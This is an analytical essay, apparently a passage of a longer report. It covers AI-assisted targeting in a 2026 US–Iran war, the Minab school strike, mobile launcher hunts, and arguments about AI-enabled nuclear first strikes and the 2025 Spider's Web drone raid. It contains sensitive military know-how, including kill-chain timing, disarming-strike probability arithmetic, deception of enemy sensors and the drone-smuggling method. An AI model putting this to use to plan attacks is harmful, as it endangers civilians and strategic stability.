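Supporters of fast targeting had some good news early in the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, saying that AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 10 March Iran was launching 90 per cent fewer ballistic missiles than at the start, though the number of launchers it had lost is disputed. On 11 March, after about 5,500 targets had been struck, President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target", but American forces went on to strike another 7,500.

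The main air campaign ended in early April after 38 days, within the "several weeks" that officials had projected, but the war continued. By June the two sides had something resembling a ceasefire, which they were continually testing, according to the journalist Missy Ryan, who chaired CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. They signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but late that month an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reports that several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed before both governments agreed to stop. Trump announced another round of strikes on 2 August.

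In July, Cooper told Washington that CENTCOM had mostly exhausted its target list, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But Iran kept fighting. *Iran live updates* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in early December the talks were stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the strait. The two sides were also still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March.

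Maven may have shortened the bombing. At half the pace, hitting 13,000 targets would have taken 76 days. But Iran's government survived and had not accepted American terms nine months later, so the faster destruction did not bring an earlier settlement. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

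John Arquilla, a veteran American defence analyst, had reached much the same conclusion in April in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026). He grants that computers greatly increased the campaign's "throughput", meaning its scale, scope and tempo, but argues that bombing an enemy's homeland rarely wins a war by itself, however efficient the bombing is. American bombers flattened cities in North Korea, but that war ended in a draw, and the United States lost in Vietnam after bombing the North for years. An enemy that expects to be bombed spreads out and disguises what matters most, and Iran kept back enough missiles, drones, mines and small boats to threaten shipping.

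Arquilla returned to the subject in August in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, proposing that AI would do more good in drones supporting troops and ships, as in Ukraine. His history is selective in places. He says bombing in 1991 did little to help the ground forces, which many historians of that war would dispute, but he concedes that 78 days of bombing in 1999 contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo. His argument is also about air power in general. If bombing alone seldom brings victory, the failure in Iran is little evidence that Maven performed badly.

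Just Security's analysis explains why speed didn't bring a settlement. The opening attack came faster than Iran's leaders could respond, but no ground force or other operation was ready to exploit their confusion, and the advantage soon faded. By killing Khamenei at the start, the United States used up its most powerful threat before any bargaining. It also gave his successors reason to believe their own survival was at stake, which made them willing to endure a great deal. American war aims also kept changing, from missiles and the nuclear programme to the regime itself and then to reopening the strait, which had been open before the war. Targeting software can't determine which of these aims matters or what Iran would accept.

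One war can't rule out the possibility that faster targeting shortens some wars. A campaign with a narrow aim might end sooner, and Just Security judges that the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 were relatively effective because their aim was narrow. But leaders may act on the promise of faster targeting before anyone has tested it. Arquilla suggests that technologists may have persuaded Trump and the Pentagon that AI would finally make air power decisive. If he is right, they expected to lose less by attacking first (*a*), whatever the actual losses turned out to be. He offers this as a plausible explanation and has no documents to support it. The possibility is still worrying because a government could make the same mistake about a rival with nuclear weapons.

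### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base and had once been part of it. Several reports cite US officials who accept that American forces hit the school, although by June the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

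Most accounts agree that the basic error was in the American target data, which was years out of date and still listed the building as part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target. The school also had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst had noted the site was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database.

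The role of AI is less certain. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a September Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven was not responsible for people leaving the wrong entry in place for about a decade, but trust in the software may help explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike.

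A slower pace of strikes does not guarantee care. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Neither was part of a campaign of hundreds of strikes a day.

Planners can spend much longer on each target than the daily number of strikes suggests, because many people work at the same time and may have had months to review a target on a prepared list. Critics of the campaign's pace often divide the day by the number of targets. Arquilla calculates that 500 strikes a day leave just under three minutes to consider each one, but this assumes that one person examines them all in turn. The school was probably on a prepared list, so the problem was how many entries there were and how few people checked them.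 If a proper review, with fresh images and a search of public sources, takes four hours, a thousand targets need 4,000 hours of work. A staff of 2,000 could finish in two hours, while a team of 20 working 40-hour weeks would need five weeks. The reduction in staff that made the Scarlet Dragon exercises famous also removes most of the people who might notice a mistake.

Requiring a person to approve each strike, known as having a human in the loop, does not solve this. A person who sees the same old data as the machine will usually agree with it, and automation bias makes objections rarer still. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment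 quality". That may be possible, but it depends on whether the armed forces spend some of the time they save on checking.

AI could do part of the checking. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This might have flagged a school that had a website. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks whether anyone assesses the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

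Maven can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes, but public disclosure of the damage can take far longer. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit a school. Investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, and the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

Inaccurate target data would also be a problem for anyone planning a disarming strike, because they would have no chance to fix mistakes afterwards. In Minab the data was wrong about a building that had stood in the same place for years. Data on mobile launchers is harder to keep accurate, since a launcher's recorded position can be out of date within an hour.

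## The hunt for Iran's mobile missile launchers, 2025–2026

China, Russia and North Korea keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. Nobody has tried to destroy such a force in war. The nearest test is the hunt for Iran's launchers, which Israel began in June 2025 and resumed with the United States in February 2026. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, but its crews relied on tunnels, dispersal and quick launches, much as a nuclear state's crews would.

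### The Scud hunt of 1991

Before 2025, the standard example of a hunt for mobile missile launchers was a failure. In January 1991, Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American pre-war estimates ranged from 400 to 1,000 missiles, with up to 50 Soviet-made mobile launchers and dozens of Iraqi ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Coalition planners marked out "Scud boxes", where aircraft waited for launchers that came out, fired and hid again within minutes. British and American special forces searched the western desert on foot and by vehicle, but the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures made their task extremely difficult, according to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*.

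The blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, recounts that aircraft knocked out 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq within days, but that Iraq never tried to launch from them. Aircrews also reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a Pentagon report, cites the official post-war survey, whose analysts found that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds. Commanders had publicly claimed to have destroyed 16 mobile launchers. Iraq said it had lost none, and Time magazine reported that United Nations inspectors had no evidence to disprove this.

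Iraq's launch rate still fell, from about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war to one a day in the last 33. GulfLINK (1996) attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt, though Iraq may also have been saving missiles. Because the rate fell while the coalition destroyed few launchers, or none, a drop in launches is weak evidence that launchers have been destroyed. American officials nevertheless relied on such evidence again in 2026.

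Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, judged that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had worked for mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and for small forces in Kosovo. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2014) doubted that the hunt for Iraq's Scuds was a good guide to nuclear war, arguing that a state planning to attack a rival's nuclear missiles would have much more at stake and would spend years gathering intelligence on them.

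### Israel's surprise attack in June 2025

According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel prepared for the attack with years of intelligence work inside Iran's missile programme, during which its agents smuggled attack drones into the country. The air attack began at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June. By 6.25 a.m. Israel had completed five waves, in which some 200 fighter jets used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets, according to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a chronology by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior military commanders and the heads of the Revolutionary Guard's missile, drone and air-defence commands.

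Armed drones then stayed over western Iran around the clock and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire. Israeli aircraft also attacked trucks carrying missiles, soldiers loading them, and the machinery Iranian engineers were using to repair launch sites. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in twelve days.

Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the pre-war force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, wrote for CEPA, a Washington research institute, that Israel's air campaign was arguably the first to hit mobile launchers at scale. He estimates that Iran still fired 500 to 600 missiles during the war.

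Surprise probably accounted for much of the success. Israel's drones were already in place, and the officers who would have organised a large salvo died in the first hours. If the claim about the 1,000-missile barrage is true, the attack greatly reduced the harm Israel suffered by striking first, which is *a* in Ellsberg's calculation. People who expect automation to encourage surprise attack can fairly cite this case. But the same success would have been useless in a nuclear war, because 150 missiles with nuclear warheads would have destroyed Israel.

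### Watching the tunnels in 2026

Iran's missile crews work from "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes a launch. Five to ten soldiers load the missile under cover and enter weather, navigation and target data, which takes an hour or more. The launcher, a truck up to 20 metres long, then drives out. At a prepared site the crew can set up and fire in about ten minutes. On a roadside or in a field, steadying the truck and redoing the calculations can add another 30 minutes. The missile leaves 15 to 20 seconds after someone presses the button, and satellites quickly detect the heat. The crew then has to pack up and hide before a drone or fighter arrives.

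In 1991 the hunters usually got their first good clue to a launcher's location when it fired. In 2026 they could often strike earlier, because Iran's air defences had collapsed and drones could wait above the tunnel exits. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that drones were monitoring a dozen known underground bases, and that these bases had gone from Iran's great advantage to its biggest weakness. The attackers collapsed some entrances and seem to have left others open so that launchers would have to come out in view of the drones.

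Iran hid some launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. But the launchers needed fresh missiles, and the supply trucks gave clues to their locations. Within about a week, Israel said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers. Ballistic missile attacks on the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on the sixth.

How much AI contributed is unclear. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American planners used it throughout the target list, but nobody has published the number of launchers that software found first. Hoffmann credits continuous drone surveillance and pre-war intelligence on bases and routes. Keeping a drone over a known tunnel entrance depends more on fuel and safe airspace than on advanced software. AI should matter more in searching a whole province for a truck hidden in a barn, but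 the record is poorer there.

### Three hundred destroyed, or 70 per cent left?

The estimates of Iran's losses are hard to reconcile:

| Date | Estimate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 120 launchers destroyed, a third of the force | Israeli claim |
| Early March 2026 | More than 300 destroyed | Israeli claim |
| Early March 2026 | Perhaps 100 to 200 left | Outside analysts |
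| Early April 2026 | About half intact | US intelligence, possibly including buried launchers |
| Early April 2026 | 20 to 25 per cent operational | Israeli military, excluding buried launchers |
| May 2026 | 70 to 75 per cent retained | US intelligence |

Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues give both April figures and most of the explanation in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. If strikes had trapped a launcher in a tunnel, Israel did not count it as surviving. American analysts may have counted it, since its crew might dig it out. A Pentagon spokesman called their report "completely wrong".

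The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that by early May Iran had regained at least partial use of about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. It also had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and a similar share of its pre-war missiles. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) adds that The Washington Post had put the launcher figure at 75 per cent. American commanders had often sealed tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside, because they were short of bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea.

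Most of these figures could be consistent with one another. Suppose a hypothetical force of 400 launchers, of which strikes destroyed 120, buried 180 and left 100 usable. A staff that counted buried launchers as losses would report 300 lost and 25 per cent operational. Once Iran had dug out all 180, it would have 280 usable launchers, or 70 per cent of the original force. The American estimate of one half in April would fit if analysts then counted only some of the buried launchers as intact. Israel's claim and the May assessment could both be roughly right, but only if "destroyed" in March included launchers that were only buried.

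The pre-war total is also uncertain. If 120 launchers were a third of the force in 2025, Iran began that war with 360 and ended it with 240. For Israel to have destroyed more than 300 in 2026, Iran must have built, repaired or recovered at least 60 in the eight months between the wars. If 100 to 200 were also left in March, Iran must have added at least 160. Iran may have added that many, or the original total may have been too low. Decoys could also have inflated the claims, as they did in 1991. Israel and the United States released dozens of videos of launchers exploding, which are too few to confirm 300 losses but show that launcher hunting had improved since 1991.

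The newest estimates are of missiles, not launchers. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports a mid-November estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and even the lower number is more than half the estimated pre-war stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, warned that such numbers can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) cites a Western official who says Iran is making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its pre-war rate.

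The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) describes satellite images of quick repairs at underground bases. These repairs may not be signs of industrial recovery, since reopening a tunnel is easier than replacing a factory. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts more than 40 ballistic-missile industry sites that Israel and the United States attacked from 2024 to 2026, including plants that made launchers. He thinks Iran is mostly assembling missiles from parts it made or bought before the war, which could still yield hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones.

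When a country is under missile attack, burying an enemy launcher in its tunnel for a month saves lives and scarce interceptors. An attacker trying to eliminate an enemy's nuclear missiles would gain much less, because crews could dig the launcher out a month later and still use it to destroy a city. The attacker would have to keep the tunnel shut indefinitely or use a nuclear weapon on it.

### How far a launcher can drive

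Horowitz stresses the delay between locating a launcher and hitting it. If the launcher drives at speed *v* during a delay of time *t*, it can be anywhere inside a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)². The table uses a speed of 40 km/h. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, an area of about 28 square km.

| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance | Area to search | Warheads needed, at least |
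|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,000 sq km | 180 |

The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was located, so halving the delay cuts that area by three-quarters. This is the best argument for taking faster kill chains seriously. On these assumptions, one nuclear warhead is enough to destroy the launcher if its known position is less than four and a half minutes old when the warhead arrives. A missile from a nearby submarine takes about ten minutes to fly 2,000 km, so even with instant analysis the launcher would have too much time to move, unless satellites kept watching it and the warhead could receive corrections in flight. Assault Breaker's designers wanted to track tanks continuously and correct the course of missiles fired at them in the same way.

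Mobile launchers mostly keep to roads and need some time to pack up, which helps attackers. But woods, bridges and garages can hide them, and once a launcher enters a tunnel, its last sighting may be useless. Over Iran, the attackers largely avoided these problems by keeping armed drones close enough to hit a launcher within minutes. They could do this because Iran was not shooting down large numbers of drones.

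### Destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker tracks launchers so well that each of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed. On average, five survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying them all to 37 per cent. An even chance of destroying them all requires 99.3 per cent for each launcher.

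Treating each launcher's survival as independent of the others is a strong assumption. Launchers that share a base may all be destroyed together, and one failed data link may save all the launchers in a region. In the extreme case, where a single hidden factor determines the outcome for every launcher, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still five. Watching a dozen tunnel exits, as the attackers did in Iran, probably links the launchers' fates in this way. That raises the chance of destroying every launcher but also the chance of destroying none, and a cautious leader might find that gamble even worse.

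Missile defence might stop missiles fired by the surviving launchers. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the number of US interceptors against long-range missiles at 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the defenders fired four interceptors at each of five incoming missiles, each carrying one warhead and no decoys, each missile would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent. If 30 warheads came, about ten would get past the 44 interceptors on average.

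If the May estimate is right, five weeks of attacks by two of the world's best air forces removed about 30 per cent of Iran's launchers, far short of 95 per cent. The air forces had many other targets and were not attempting the kind of disarming strike that nuclear planners imagine. But they had weeks to correct their mistakes, while a nuclear attacker would have minutes.

### Is China's force easier to destroy than Iran's?

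In some ways, mobile launchers were easier to hunt in Iran than they would be in a nuclear war. Iranian crews revealed themselves each time they fired, and had to reload. A nuclear launcher can hold its fire until a single launch, which may be all that deterrence requires. China and Russia are also much larger than Iran and have working air defences. But an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would face fewer limits in other ways, since it would not have to rely on sealing tunnels to trap the launchers inside.

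In 2025, soon after the Israeli campaign and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, CSIS used a model developed in 2020 by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's missile force would survive an American nuclear strike. In the model, no silo-based missiles survive a strike today, and at most two or three survive one in 2035. Few mobile launchers survive if they are hit in their peacetime garrisons. Even with the force on high alert and more launchers in service, no more than 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, survive a strike in the 2030s.

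These numbers would worry any Chinese planner, but they depend on assumed probabilities of detecting a launcher, which nobody has tested over China. CSIS warns against trying to exploit the weakness. The United States would have to keep perhaps half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, many of its conventional missiles could not reach the inland silos, and it could not count on flying drones over China as it did over Iran. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could also devastate American cities. But supporters of larger missile defences want to be able to stop an attack of about that size, which is one reason Beijing objects to those defences.

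### Pimpale's case for an AI-enabled first strike

Pimpale accepts that no state could carry out a disarming strike today. He argues that the obstacle is mainly cost, and that a country with a large lead in AI could overcome it by the mid-2030s. Automated engineering would make satellites, missiles and interceptors about ten times cheaper. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that track trucks across a continent, accurate missiles that arrive before the victim can respond, and some 100,000 interceptors in orbit to shoot down any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

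The radar satellites are the most plausible part. Pimpale thinks a constellation able to track trucks continuously is possible without any advantage in AI, and the United States plans the first launches of such a system for 2028. He also points out that each truck carries one missile, so launchers can't overwhelm a defence with a salvo the way a submarine can.

The tenfold saving is harder to believe. Pimpale supports it with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all that work for free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would limit the fall in total costs to two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require large cuts in production costs. Pimpale expects some, because part of production is office work and specialised components cost far more than their materials.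 But welding, testing and launching may not speed up so easily, and he concedes that physical experiments would eventually limit what AI could do.

Pimpale acknowledges that within months a defender could cover patrol roads with metal mesh tunnels that block radar, lay cloth over the mesh to block cameras, and build decoy launchers. He estimates that the attacker would need two to five years to build its system, so the plan works best if the attacker can hide the system's purpose, for example by adding radar to communications satellites. Hiding 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be much harder. Pimpale argues that the side with better AI would adapt faster, and that the defender would be left with fixed, costly shelters instead of a cheap mobile force. That would be a serious loss for China or Russia, but it would not disarm them.

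Horowitz and Pimpale disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because Chinese and Russian launchers then sit in known garrisons and nobody has to track them. Horowitz stresses how hard it is to find launchers that an alerted enemy is hiding, and sets aside attacks that come without any warning. If both are right, the danger is greatest before a crisis or in its first hours. Dispersing the launchers would make them safer, but a rival that had thought about attacking would see its chance disappearing and might also mistake the dispersal for preparation to fire. A state could avoid the problem by keeping some launchers on patrol at all times, but that would mean more wear and more nuclear weapons on public roads.

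Hoffmann presumes that, as the strikes disrupted central control, Iran relied more on small units that were authorized in advance to fire and sometimes acted on their own initiative. The result was smaller and less coordinated attacks with conventional missiles. A nuclear state that delegated launch authority this way would be harder to disarm, but a launcher crew under attack, perhaps cut off from headquarters, could start a nuclear war by mistake.

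Most nuclear forces include more than mobile launchers, and Pimpale concedes that no country can now find all of another's missile submarines. He hopes that radar satellites will detect their wakes, lasers will find them down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones will then follow them. But clouds and sea ice block the lasers, and Horowitz notes that monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. China's missile submarines are more exposed than American ones. CSIS reports that they are far noisier and that China keeps only one of its six on patrol at a time.

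### Hiding against finding

AI can also help the side that hides. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) include hiding versus finding among those four competitions. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the argument, a defender could use "fog of war machines", software that plans deception much as Maven plans strikes. It would direct decoys, send false radio traffic, move real units while no satellite is overhead and let the enemy see just enough to add to the confusion. An article in War on the Rocks had proposed the idea several years earlier.

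The RAND researchers' stronger reason to expect hiding to keep working is that no program, however intelligent, can analyse information that the sensors never collected. A launcher inside a mountain gives off very little for sensors to detect. They also give a weaker, mathematical reason, which is that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and software often finds good approximate answers to such problems.

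*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops are already learning to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also train to feed false data into the enemy's systems. If 100 real launchers were mixed with 400 convincing decoys, an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would need to hit all 500 to be sure of hitting the real ones, and taking time to sort them would let the real launchers move. Convincing decoys take effort to build and operate, since they have to look right to several kinds of sensor and move about as real launchers do.

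Deception prevents an attack only if the attacker knows it may have been deceived. In 1991, American commanders believed they had destroyed launchers when most of their targets were probably something else. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while governments trust a new technology more than its performance justifies. A leader who was confident in a mistaken count of an enemy's launchers would expect little damage from retaliation after striking first, and would discover the real damage only after the surviving missiles had been fired.

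## Strikes on nuclear-armed states in 2025: Russian bombers and the India–Pakistan conflict

Unlike Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to answer the attacks on its launchers, Pakistan and Russia were nuclear-armed when they came under sudden attack within a month of each other in 2025. Neither used nuclear weapons in response. On 10 May Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including one in the city that houses the army's headquarters. On 1 June Ukrainian drones burned Russian bombers designed to carry nuclear cruise missiles.

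### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's Security Service spent 18 months preparing the June attack, which used drones costing $600 to $1,000 each. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that agents smuggled around 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia. They hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. The Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases at set times. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, the drones took off, and the trucks then blew up.

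Ukraine says it used 117 drones in the attack. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases, including Ukrainka in the Far East, where the attack failed because the explosives went off on the way there. All known aircraft losses were at Olenya, in the Arctic, and Belaya, a Siberian base more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

The last stage was very fast because the trucks were parked close to their targets. A drone flying at 100 km/h from a truck 5 km away arrives in three minutes, and CEPA's *The Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* argues that the short distance made Russian air defences useless. Twelve days later, Israel opened its attack on Iran with the help of drones smuggled in beforehand.

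Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of four, even leaving out Russia's:

| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Security Service, June 2025 | 41 | Most of the 41 |
| President Zelensky | 41 | Nearly half |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| NATO | More than 13 | 10 to 13 |
| Janes | 14, possibly 22 | 12 |
| Russian Foreign Ministry | No number given | None |

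Janes has the best evidence, because its analysts matched videos of the attack to satellite images taken before and after. They counted seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a transport plane destroyed. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives the same breakdown and found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160, Russia's other strategic bomber. The Security Service of Ukraine said in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that 41 aircraft were "hit", but in a later commemorative statement, *June 1, 2025*, it described all 41 as destroyed. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the news agency TASS that the aircraft were only damaged and would be restored (Reuters, *Russia Says It Will Repair Bombers Damaged by Ukraine's Drones*, 2025), which is very hard to believe given the satellite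 images.

The reported percentages vary even more. Ukraine claimed to have hit 34 per cent of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main airfields, the Financial Times reported about 20 per cent of operational long-range aircraft, and CSIS cites experts who say up to 70 per cent of working strategic bombers were damaged or destroyed. Eleven destroyed bombers would be 70 per cent of the working fleet only if Russia had about 16 in flying condition before the attack.

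Ukraine destroyed a little over one per cent of Russia's strategic nuclear carriers, which is the share that matters for the nuclear balance. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, estimates that Russia began the year with 60 to 73 strategic bombers, so the seven destroyed were about a tenth of them. Bombers made up 12 to 13 per cent of the carriers that Russia declared under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons until February 2026. Ukraine did not hit the missiles in silos, on trucks or in submarines.

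### What the drones' software did

The Security Service said that its drones combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms" with human control. Some lost their signal and switched to a planned route, and their warheads went off on contact with the target. Neither function requires much AI. Released footage shows ArduPilot, free software popular with hobbyists that can fly a drone through stored waypoints without a pilot. Most of the time, people steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, probably from Ukraine.

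It is less clear whether the drones could recognise a bomber. CSIS cites reports that Ukrainian planners studied retired Soviet bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and thinks the resulting profiles were probably used to train image-recognition software. But it acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike, and CEPA found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final seconds. Winberg, in *We have the technology*, credits pilots and pre-planned GPS routes instead. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an Institute for the Study of War assessment from the same month, drones with machine vision could lock on to a target from an image but could not tell targets apart by themselves.

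So Spider's Web is good evidence about cheap drones and patient smuggling, but poor evidence about AI. Recognition software could matter more in a similar attack, because Russia could switch off mobile data around its air bases. That would cut off a remote pilot but would not stop a drone that could find a bomber on its own.

### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Seven months before the attack, Putin had approved a new nuclear doctrine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) sets out five conditions that make nuclear use possible. Two of them, a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies and an attack with weapons of mass destruction, plainly did not apply. The other three are closer calls:

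- An adversary acts against critically important state or military infrastructure, and its loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Ukraine did attack part of the nuclear force, but the loss of seven bombers could not have stopped Russia from retaliating.
- Conventional aggression creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. This is a looser test than the one in the 2020 doctrine, which, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains, required a threat to "the very existence of the state". A raid on parked aircraft hardly meets either.
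- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border. The Belfer Center lists this condition as entirely new in 2024. The Ukrainian drones took off inside Russia, a point that USCC's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* also makes, so they never met it.

Another paragraph of Russia's nuclear doctrine, which could have been more dangerous, treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the "participation or support" of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both. Ukraine depends on weapons from the United States, Britain and France, so Moscow could have used that paragraph to blame any of them.

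Russia's nuclear doctrine is a poor guide to when Russia would use nuclear weapons. Its conditions only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president decides. ABC News' *Putin sees no need for nuclear weapons to win in Ukraine* noted in 2024 that Ukrainian raids on early-warning radars and bomber bases could already have qualified under the older doctrine, yet Putin said he saw no threat that warranted using nuclear weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in November 2026 that Ukrainian and Western actions had since created situations in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Moscow had seen no "direct necessity" for it. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites the Institute for the Study of War's view that such threats are meant to make Western governments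 restrain Ukraine.

### Moscow's response

Putin told Trump by telephone that Russia would have to respond, but his public remarks on 4 June focused on bridge bombings and did not mention the bombers. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Confirms Putin Raised Retaliation to Ukraine’s Airbase Attacks* (2025) quotes his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, promising retaliation "as and when our military deems it appropriate". On 6 June Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities, using only conventional weapons. Its defence ministry called the attack a response to "terrorist acts".

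According to the Kremlin, Trump also assured Putin that the United States had had no information about the preparations. That removed one reason to call the raid a joint attack. Ukraine had claimed responsibility at once, which also reduced doubt about who was behind it. Starchak asks what a government would do if nobody claimed such an attack. A Russian leader unsure whether to blame Kyiv or Washington would have faced a much harder decision.

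On 11 June Ryabkov said that Russia's deterrent had "not suffered significant damage" (Fratsyvir, *Russia’s nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*). He had an obvious reason to play down a humiliation, but he was also denying that Ukraine had met the doctrine's condition about disrupting a nuclear response. A government preparing to escalate would probably not have wanted that on record.

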